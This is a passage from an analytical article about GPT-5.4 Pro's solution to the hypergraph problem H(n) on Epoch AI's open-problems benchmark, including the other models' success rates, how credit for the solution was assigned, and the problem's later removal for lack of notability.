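*GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026), a news item about Epoch's test results, gives the date of 6 March. The problem in its title is a different one, from FrontierMath's older set of questions with known answers. If Barreto and Price had no early access to GPT-5.4 Pro, the work from first prompt to announcement probably took less than three weeks. Brian would then have had days, or at most a couple of weeks, to check the proof, which seems enough for an argument of this length.

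Epoch must have marked the problem as solved by 23 March, because the announcement refers readers to the problem's page for the transcript and the other models' solutions. The exact day isn't on record. Epoch's change log for the benchmark has an entry for 5 March, about a different problem, and then nothing until 27 June.

Brian intends to write the solution up for publication, perhaps with further results inspired by the model's ideas, and Barreto and Price can be coauthors if they wish. No paper or preprint seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The fullest written versions are still the report that GPT-5.4 Pro produced at the end of the conversation, *A constant-factor lower bound for H(n)*, and the paper source that Math, Inc. keeps with its Lean files.

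After the formal proof, a journal's referees would have little to add on whether the lower bounds are correct. They could still look for earlier work, because neither a verifier nor Lean can detect whether someone has already published the same construction under another name. The main evidence so far that the construction is new is that Brian and the few others who knew the problem had not found it. An eight-month wait is not unusual in mathematics. Brian and Larson released their own paper in August 2019, and a journal published it in 2021.

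## Which other models could solve it?

Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all solved the full problem by 23 March 2026, when Epoch announced the first solution. Slightly older models had failed, and so had GPT-5.4 Pro when Epoch tested it before its release.

### The failures before the solution

In Epoch AI's web-app tests for the January launch, GPT-5.2 Pro failed the warm-up, the single challenge and the full problem, and Gemini 3 Deep Think failed the full problem, according to the archived copy of Epoch's page. The live page no longer shows these results because Epoch stopped displaying failed attempts on 27 June 2026, according to its change log.

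The warm-up that GPT-5.2 Pro failed was unusually hard. Its target was Page's record, which even GPT-5.4 Pro's first answer falls short of, and its prompt didn't include the recursion for k_n. The failure looks worse than it is because Epoch AI reported at launch that the models could generally solve the warm-ups, and took this as a sign that they understood the instructions.

Epoch then tested GPT-5.4 Pro, with early access from OpenAI. The model solved none of the open problems. According to Epoch, it made some new observations on one of them, but the problem's contributor had anticipated observations of that form and considered them relatively uninteresting. In its announcement, Epoch didn't name that problem or give the prompt or the number of attempts. The test can't have used the software in which other models later succeeded, because Epoch didn't finish that software until after Barreto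 and Price had their solution.

### Epoch's runs in its scaffold

That software is a scaffold, a program around a model that gives it tools, a token budget and repeated attempts. Epoch ran six models in it, four times each. The first three were recent models, and each succeeded at least once. Epoch then tried three others to find the earliest model that could solve the problem. The labels "xhigh" and "max" refer to settings that make a model reason for longer before it answers.

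| Model | Company | Successes in four attempts | Lowest plausible success rate | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 2 | 10% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 2 | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | Anthropic | 1 | 1% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 0 | 0% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (max) | Anthropic | 0 | 0% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot | 0 | 0% | 53% |

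The successes are from Epoch AI's page on the problem, and the last two columns are calculated from them, as explained below. Epoch also wanted to run Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google had already withdrawn it. GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved the problem first, isn't in the table either, because Epoch has published no success rate for it.

A success here means less than GPT-5.4 Pro's did. A function can pass the verifier without a proof. GPT-5.4 Pro included a self-contained proof for every n in its first reply, but Epoch did not check whether the three successful models could write one. The prompt also didn't require the best possible constant, so these runs don't show whether the other models could have reached n ln n.

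Epoch AI has documented the scaffold's settings for July 2026, but not for March. In July, besides web search and the limit of one million tokens, models had a Python tool and a command line. When a model's working memory filled up, it condensed its earlier work and continued. The March version may have been similar. The official prompt gives the location of an example file, so the models could presumably at least open files.

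Readers on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, looked through the logs that Epoch published. According to their comments, Claude Opus 4.6 received instructions to test and verify its work, along with regular updates on how many tokens it had used. One reader put its total at around 250,000 tokens, a quarter of the July limit. That figure is rough at best, since it comes from a forum comment about a single run. No comparable count seems to be available for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

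The instruction to test matters because small hypergraphs are quick to check. A model that can run code can find errors in its hypergraph and try another before submitting an answer, so one "attempt" in the scaffold may include dozens of discarded constructions. A person who sends one message to a chatbot can get the same benefit only if the app lets the model run code and the model does so.

### What four attempts can show

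Four failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of four failures is (1 − p)⁴, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.53. A model that solves the problem slightly more than half the time would therefore still fail all four attempts about once in 20 tests, so the table gives 53 per cent as the upper limit for the three models with no successes. The other limits use the same 5 per cent cut-off. An upper limit is the success rate at which a model would do as badly as it did, or worse, once in 20 tests, and a lower limit is the rate at which it would do as well as it did, or better, equally often.

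The ranges overlap too much to rank the successful models. Claude Opus 4.6 could easily be as good at this problem as the two models that solved it twice. The results also don't show that GPT-5.2 was worse than GPT-5.4. If the two were equally good and had two successes between them in eight attempts, GPT-5.4 would have both about 21 per cent of the time. For the two Claude models, which had one success between them, the corresponding figure is 50 per cent.

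Across all the runs, the five successes came from the 12 attempts by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. If all six models were equally good, that would happen by luck only about 2 per cent of the time. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 isn't a predecessor of any of the successful models, so its failures may have more to do with the company that made it than with its release date. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models, where each new version has a direct predecessor in the table, the newer models succeeded in three of eight attempts and the older ones in none of eight, and the probability rises to 10 per cent. The newer models were probably better at this problem, but Epoch's runs are too few to identify the first model that could solve it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that GPT-5.2's success rate was below 10 per cent, Epoch would have needed 29 failures in a row.

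Controls like this are still worth having, and reports of mathematical results by AI often lack them. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* argues, about a different result, that a new solution shows progress only if earlier models could not have produced it. Otherwise the explanation might be a long search through many problems, an unusually easy problem, or better elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do). In that essay's case, a mathematician reproduced the result with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already available to everyone. Epoch's comparison deals with elicitation fairly well, since it used the same scaffold for old and new models. But it left out GPT-5.2 Pro, the stronger version of GPT-5.2. The only recorded failures of GPT-5.2 Pro are from the web app.

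Three companies' models became able to solve the problem within a few months of each other. A simple explanation is that different models can often solve the same questions. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined 32 runs of GPT-5 with five other groups of runs, by various models, on FrontierMath's questions with known answers. The runs together solved 165 of the 290 questions, and 140 of those were solved in two or more groups. Epoch concluded that if one model can solve a question, another probably can too. The overlap is weaker evidence because several of the groups consisted only of OpenAI's models, but the hypergraph results fit the same pattern. Some readers on Hacker News found the timing suspicious, and one wondered whether somebody had quietly solved a similar problem and sold the solution to all three companies as training data,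 but nobody produced evidence for this.

### Could the models have looked up the answer?

The three models that succeeded are unlikely to have copied the solution from the web, even if the March scaffold had web search, as the July version did. Epoch AI reports that it finished the scaffold after Barreto and Price's solution, and its 23 March announcement already includes all three models' successes. The runs therefore took place between the first solution and its announcement, a period of a few weeks at most.

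By then, though, it was already public that a solution existed. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* (2026), a review of first reactions to the model, quotes a post by Leeham, evidently Price, saying that he had sent a potential solution to Barreto two days earlier and that it had gone to Greg Burnham at Epoch for verification before any other solution. This suggests that Price got the answer from GPT-5.4 Pro. Finding the post would have given a model the information that the problem was solvable, but nothing about how to solve it.

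Epoch hasn't given the exact dates of its runs or of the transcript's publication, so they could have overlapped by a few days. But a model that found the transcript could simply have copied the Python function from the first answer, and would probably have succeeded more often than one to two times in four. A reader of the logs on Hacker News also described Claude Opus 4.6 trying many different approaches, which a model that already had the answer would be unlikely to do. However, the official prompt doesn't forbid searching, so any model with web search could have read the proof of the upper bound in Brian and Larson's paper and used it.

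The announcement doesn't mention the runs of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, so they may have come later. If so, their failures are at least as informative, because a published solution could only have helped these models.

### Why GPT-5.4 Pro failed for Epoch

Chance alone could explain why GPT-5.4 Pro failed for Epoch and then succeeded for Barreto and Price, depending on how many attempts Epoch made. The table gives the probability that a model fails every time:

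| True success rate | One attempt | Four attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 25% | 75% | 32% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |

If Epoch ran the model only once on each problem, bad luck is enough to explain its failure on this one. If the model failed ten times, bad luck would be plausible only if its success rate was low. One attempt, or very few, seems more likely because GPT-5.4 Pro is expensive and Epoch had a whole benchmark to run, but this is a guess.

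The number of tries with GPT-5.4 Pro matters as well, and Barreto and Price were not the only people who could use Epoch's published prompts. If 20 people had each tried the problem once, with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been 88 per cent, and the announcement would have named whoever succeeded. Nobody knows how many people tried, but Jaff was evidently one of them. Epoch had seen the effect of repetition in its own tests of GPT-5.4. Epoch AI reports that it ran the standard version ten extra times on FrontierMath's hardest questions with known answers, and one of those runs solved a question that no model had solved before.

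The wording of the typed prompt is the least supported explanation, since three models succeeded in Epoch's scaffold without it. One was the standard version of GPT-5.4, which is cheaper than GPT-5.4 Pro. The wording could still have raised the odds of success in a chat window, because the scaffold had other ways to keep a model working, such as the instruction to test and the running token count. Distinguishing a 25 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one with reasonable reliability would take about 60 attempts with each prompt.

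Another possibility is that OpenAI changed GPT-5.4 Pro or its settings between Epoch's pre-release test and Price's use of the model. There is no recorded evidence of a change that would matter here.

Someone could still measure GPT-5.4 Pro's success rate on Brian's problem with web search switched off, as long as OpenAI keeps the model available. Testing newer models would be less informative, because the solution has been online since March and may be in their training data.

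## Does it count as an AI solution, and to a problem that matters?

Whether the solution counts as the AI's has turned out to be an easier question than whether the problem matters. Epoch AI tried to prepare for both questions before any model had solved a problem. In its January 2026 launch post, it called the benchmark "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". It also listed five circumstances in which an AI solution might need a caveat, so that nobody could accuse it of changing its standards later.

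### The five caveats

The first caveat is that a solution may be a collaboration, typically one in which an AI system works out some examples and a person generalises them into a complete solution. The more of the conceptual work the AI does, the better the evidence that AI is advancing. In the hypergraph conversation, GPT-5.4 Pro supplied both the constructions and the general proofs.

Second, there might be prior art, an existing result that already contains most of the solution but was unknown to the mathematicians who had tried the problem. Epoch exempts solutions that adapt known results in new ways, since much ordinary research does the same. The known result closest to the model's construction is Brian and Larson's proof of the upper bound. Brian knew that proof but had found it hard to turn into a construction, so the exemption seems to apply. An older version of the construction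 could still turn up, perhaps in computer scientists' work on unique coverage.

The third caveat is that conventional computing might solve a problem with less mathematical insight than anyone expected. In Epoch's example, a model suggests a good search algorithm and a company then runs it on a supercomputer for a month. In this case, GPT-5.4 Pro's proof is short enough to check by hand, and the model's computer search for small n came only after it had solved Epoch's problem.

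A verifier can also accept a solution that achieves less than the mathematician intended. The full problem left some room for this because it didn't take Page's better bound into account, but GPT-5.4 Pro also gave a proof for every n from 15 on. The concern applies more to the other models, whose solutions Epoch accepted without a proof.

The last caveat, sample bias, applies fully. AI systems may be unusually good at problems that a program can check, in which case success on the benchmark would be weak evidence of their ability in the rest of mathematics. Dan Romik, a mathematician on the benchmark's editorial board, also writes in the board's commentary for Epoch AI that the format favours finding a counterexample over proving that all objects of some kind have a property.

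The theorem about H(n) consists of an upper bound and a lower bound. The upper bound, which Brian and Larson had already proved, is a statement about all hypergraphs. The lower bound, which was left for GPT-5.4 Pro, needs only good examples. This doesn't reduce the credit the model deserves, but it limits what the result shows about its ability to prove general statements like the upper bound.

### Epoch's rules for credit

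Epoch AI's page for the problem still has the label "Solved (AI)", but the meaning of that label has changed since March. According to Epoch's change log, until September a problem counted as solved by AI only if the AI had obtained the result completely autonomously. Epoch marked all other solved problems as solved by humans.

Two decisions in August 2026 are a better guide to how Epoch applied the requirement of complete autonomy than the literal wording, since someone has to write the prompt.

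The first was about the Mathieu group M23, which has 10,200,960 elements and is one of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional building blocks of group theory. A polynomial's Galois group is the group of symmetries of its roots, and the task was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is M23. Mathematicians had found polynomials for the other 25 sporadic groups in the 1980s. *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gave an explicit polynomial for M23.

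They had used two Claude models and one ChatGPT model to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out other approaches, devise computational strategies and check results. AI wrote none of the paper's text, and the final verification used ordinary algebra software.

It is hard to say how much of that project's central idea came from AI. The method starts from seven candidate curves. One would expect all seven to behave alike over the rational numbers, which would have made the method fail, but one curve turned out to be special. Huang and colleagues call this miraculous and have no conceptual explanation for it. Much of the discovery therefore consisted of deciding what to compute and finding a way to compute it, and the models had helped with computational strategy. One of the mathematicians said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and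 AI reasoning, and another said that people had made some of the most important decisions. Epoch required the core ideas to come unambiguously from AI, so on 11 August it marked M23 as solved by humans.

A day later, Epoch marked another problem, finding a Hadamard matrix of size 668, as solved by AI. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians believe that one exists for every size divisible by four, and 668 was the smallest such size for which nobody had found one. A researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch called its decision provisional and said it would revise the label if people turned out to have contributed significantly to the core mathematical ideas.

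Having three people on the team didn't rule out the AI label, so in practice the test was who came up with the ideas. Epoch AI acknowledges that this test also depended heavily on what the authors said, which is a weakness because an AI company has a commercial reason to credit its model and academics have professional reasons to credit themselves. The method behind the matrix is also less clear than the hypergraph construction. The blog post *new hadamard matrices* guesses that it was some combination of new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing and software that kept improving a near-miss until it was exact. If that is right, the January caveat about conventional computing is more relevant to the matrix than to the hypergraphs.

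On 16 September, Epoch added a third label, "human + AI", for problems in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous. It had seen several cases in which people actively directed an AI through many rounds and would probably not have succeeded without it. Epoch then relabelled several problems without naming them in its log. M23 and the Hadamard matrix were last named in the August entries, where M23 was labelled human and the matrix provisionally AI, so their current labels are uncertain. M23 looks like an obvious candidate for the new label.

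The new label can matter a good deal in a simple count, because Epoch suggests counting "human + AI" as AI in analyses that allow only "human" or "AI". If M23 did get the new label, its classification in such an analysis changed from human to AI without any new facts about who had done what.

The solution to the hypergraph problem qualifies as an AI solution under the test about core ideas, and under the autonomy rule if that rule permits an opening prompt. It would also count as AI in a two-way tally, even with the new label.

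### Did people steer the model to the answer?

A sceptic can accept all of that and still think "AI solution" is a generous label. People chose the problem. Before that, Brian and Larson had turned a question about infinite series into one about finite hypergraphs, which was a substantial piece of mathematics. Epoch and Brian had also put the problem into a form that a program could check, and Daniel Litt, another member of the editorial board, points out in the commentary for Epoch AI that this kind of work can involve interesting mathematics too. Later in the conversation, the user supplied the paper and told the model that a better constant was conjectured. On this view, GPT-5.4 Pro did only what was left after people had decided what to ask and whether the first answer was good enough.

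The model's first answer met the benchmark's requirement before the user had mentioned the paper or the conjecture. The benchmark was designed to test whether AI can solve a problem that mathematicians have posed, so it doesn't count against the model that someone else posed this one. A human mathematician who solved Brian's problem from the same prompt would get full credit for the solution.

The sceptic has a stronger case on the conjecture. No one has published a run in which a model reached n ln n without a person asking for a better constant. By a strict standard of autonomy, that part of the result might belong under "human + AI". But Epoch created that label for cases where people direct an AI actively and repeatedly, and asking once how far the constant could go barely fits that description. It seems fair to credit the model with the proof and the user with asking for it.

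People can argue about this in detail only because Epoch published the conversation. AI companies often don't publish theirs. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, but only ten of the proofs came with the prompts, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). For the rest, an outsider can check the mathematics but has little way to judge how much a person contributed.

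### Below the bar

On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI expanded the benchmark to 50 problems and removed Brian's. Epoch said that, in hindsight, the problem "did not meet our minimum bar for notability", and noted on the problem's page that this was true "regardless of the content of the AI solution".

Epoch would have retired the problem anyway. It had said in January that it would remove solved problems, because a later model could look up the answer. Solving a problem retired for that reason still shows that AI has solved something notable. But in July Epoch's reason became that the problem fell below its bar, so the solution no longer counts as evidence of that.

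Epoch hasn't said exactly why the problem fell short, but the definitions it published that month suggest a reason. A problem in the lowest tier, still called "moderately interesting", must be at least ten years old, have been studied by at least two independent teams, and have connections to broader questions. Brian and Larson released their paper in August 2019, so H(n) was not quite seven years old. It is also doubtful that two independent teams had worked on it, since Page, who had improved the lower bound, was Brian's student.

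If those were the grounds, Epoch's remark about the solution makes sense, because a problem's age and the number of teams that have tried it don't depend on how someone eventually solves it. Even a proof of Brian and Larson's full conjecture, which was much more than Epoch had asked for, couldn't change either one.

These criteria measure how long a problem has gone unsolved, which is only loosely related to how much it matters, since a recent question can also be important. But an old problem is somewhat less likely to be open just because few people have looked at it. Such neglect is a reasonable worry about H(n), because Brian estimated that only about ten mathematicians knew the problem well. An older copy of Epoch AI's M23 page, *Inverse Galois*, gives about 100 for that problem. Both problems had an estimated 5–10 serious attempts, yet M23 was rated a "major advance", so a problem's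 significance evidently depends on more than the number of serious attempts.

Brian thinks more highly of his problem than Epoch now does. He called the result "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting". In January he had rated the problem "moderately interesting", but the two opinions are compatible, since a mathematician can love a question that he knows few colleagues care about. He also expected a solution to be publishable and to lead to further work, which is still reasonable, although no paper has appeared yet.

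Thomas Bloom, the third member of the board, writes that all the problems interest at least some mathematicians, and that tastes differ too much to expect more. Brian's problem would meet that standard. Litt admits that he doesn't care for some of the problems in the benchmark but is willing to defer to specialists. For H(n), those specialists are largely Brian and his collaborators, so Brian, who contributed the problem, would in effect be rating it himself. That was roughly the arrangement in January, when contributors rated the problems, but by July the board was reviewing submissions for notability.

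The solution can also be interesting in ways that the problem wasn't. Bloom suggests asking whether a method is new or a synthesis of existing ideas, and whether it solves other problems. The hypergraph solution looks more like a synthesis. It combines a recursion with weights that Brian and Larson had used for the opposite bound, though the substitution lemma makes the combination work, which they hadn't managed. This fits Epoch AI's remark in July that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had consisted of applying known techniques. The method has no known application to another problem so far.

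### Was it the first?

An AI system had already solved another problem on the benchmark when Epoch announced the hypergraph result as the first AI solution. Epoch AI's *Explicit Deformations of Algebras* describes that problem, which the mathematician Gergely Bérczi contributed. GPT-5.2 Pro solved it in a scaffold built by David Turturean, who also worked on the later proof about the 2-adic Galois group.

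The problem asked for a way to turn one algebra continuously into another. An algebra here is a system of expressions that one can add and multiply. The first consists of polynomials in one variable t, where t²² and all higher powers count as zero. The second, the "spider" algebra, has three variables x, y and z, where the eighth power of each variable and the product of any two different variables count as zero. Both algebras have dimension 22, which for the spider comes from the number 1 and seven powers of each variable. The solver had to write down a family of algebras depending on a parameter ε that gives the spider when ε is 0 and a copy of the first algebra for every other value.

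Mathematicians already knew that such a family exists, but the proof doesn't produce one. Bérczi had hoped that a solution in this case would point to a general method. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved it, Epoch concluded that there was no reason to expect this and that a single example wouldn't be publishable on its own, and it removed the problem. The change log dates the removal to 5 March, while the problem's page has an update from 12 March. The page now has the labels "Solved (AI)" and "Novel example".

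GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem from the collection before GPT-5.4 Pro did, but Epoch had disqualified that problem by the time of its announcement on 23 March. The hypergraph result was therefore the first AI solution to a problem that Epoch still considered worthy of the benchmark. It kept that status for about four months, until the hypergraph problem was removed too. If removing a problem cancels its solution, as it did for the algebras, the hypergraph result can no longer claim to be first.

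### What happens when the bar comes afterwards

Preregistration works because people commit themselves before they know the outcome. In January, Epoch AI encouraged readers to draw conclusions like "AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but no major advances yet". Such a conclusion depends on the tiers being accurate. The five caveats covered doubts about how a model had solved a problem, but not the possibility that Epoch would later find the problem itself not notable enough.

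In its July FAQ, Epoch AI explains that the board chose the lower tier when in doubt, because it would be "disappointing to downgrade a problem's notability after it was solved". Brian's problem was already in the lowest tier, so the only way to downgrade it was to remove it.

Bloom warns in the commentary for Epoch AI that the board may have to revise its view of a problem's difficulty if a solution turns out simpler than expected. That is reasonable, since a short proof is new evidence about how hard the problem was. But by Epoch's own account, the solution to Brian's problem gave no new evidence about its notability. Everything that made the problem fall short was therefore already true in January, and the removal corrected a mistake in the original selection. The removal may also reflect a higher standard. AI had done much more impressive mathematics by July, so Epoch had reason to ask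 more of its problems to keep the benchmark informative.

Correcting a mistake is better than leaving it, but there is a risk that solved problems get more scrutiny than unsolved ones. Epoch noticed the fault in the algebra problem only after GPT-5.2 Pro had solved it. According to the change log, Epoch removed two problems for lack of significance, both after AI had solved them. It removed three others for technical reasons, including the knot problem, which had the top rating of "breakthrough", and a problem about a counterexample that might not exist at a size the verifier could handle. If Epoch questioned a problem's importance only after AI had solved it, the benchmark would make it look as if AI never solved anything important.

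Two cases can't establish such a bias. Less significant problems probably tend to be easier, so AI would likely solve them first even if Epoch reviewed every problem equally carefully. The July removal also accompanied a review by the new board and was not an isolated response to one solution. Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers* describes another combinatorics problem, rated "moderately interesting" and labeled "Unsolved", whose main upper bound dates from 1978. Unlike Brian's problem, it easily passes a ten-year test. If Epoch had kept an unsolved problem as recent and as little known as Brian's, that would be evidence of bias.

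A simple safeguard is to keep solved problems on the list with their original ratings and put any later judgment beside them. Epoch has partly done this for Brian's problem, whose page still shows the rating "Moderately interesting" above the note about its removal. Its newer benchmark, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, is stricter. It uses a fixed set of 68 problems that Bloom chose in advance for their interest and difficulty. The models work autonomously, with a budget of $300 per problem, and must write their proofs in Lean. These rules also settle most arguments about human steering. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, and Epoch AI lists them all.

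The hypergraph result is small compared with the AI mathematics of late 2026. First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research problems, reported in October that the best system had solved nine out of ten within 24 hours without human input. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.
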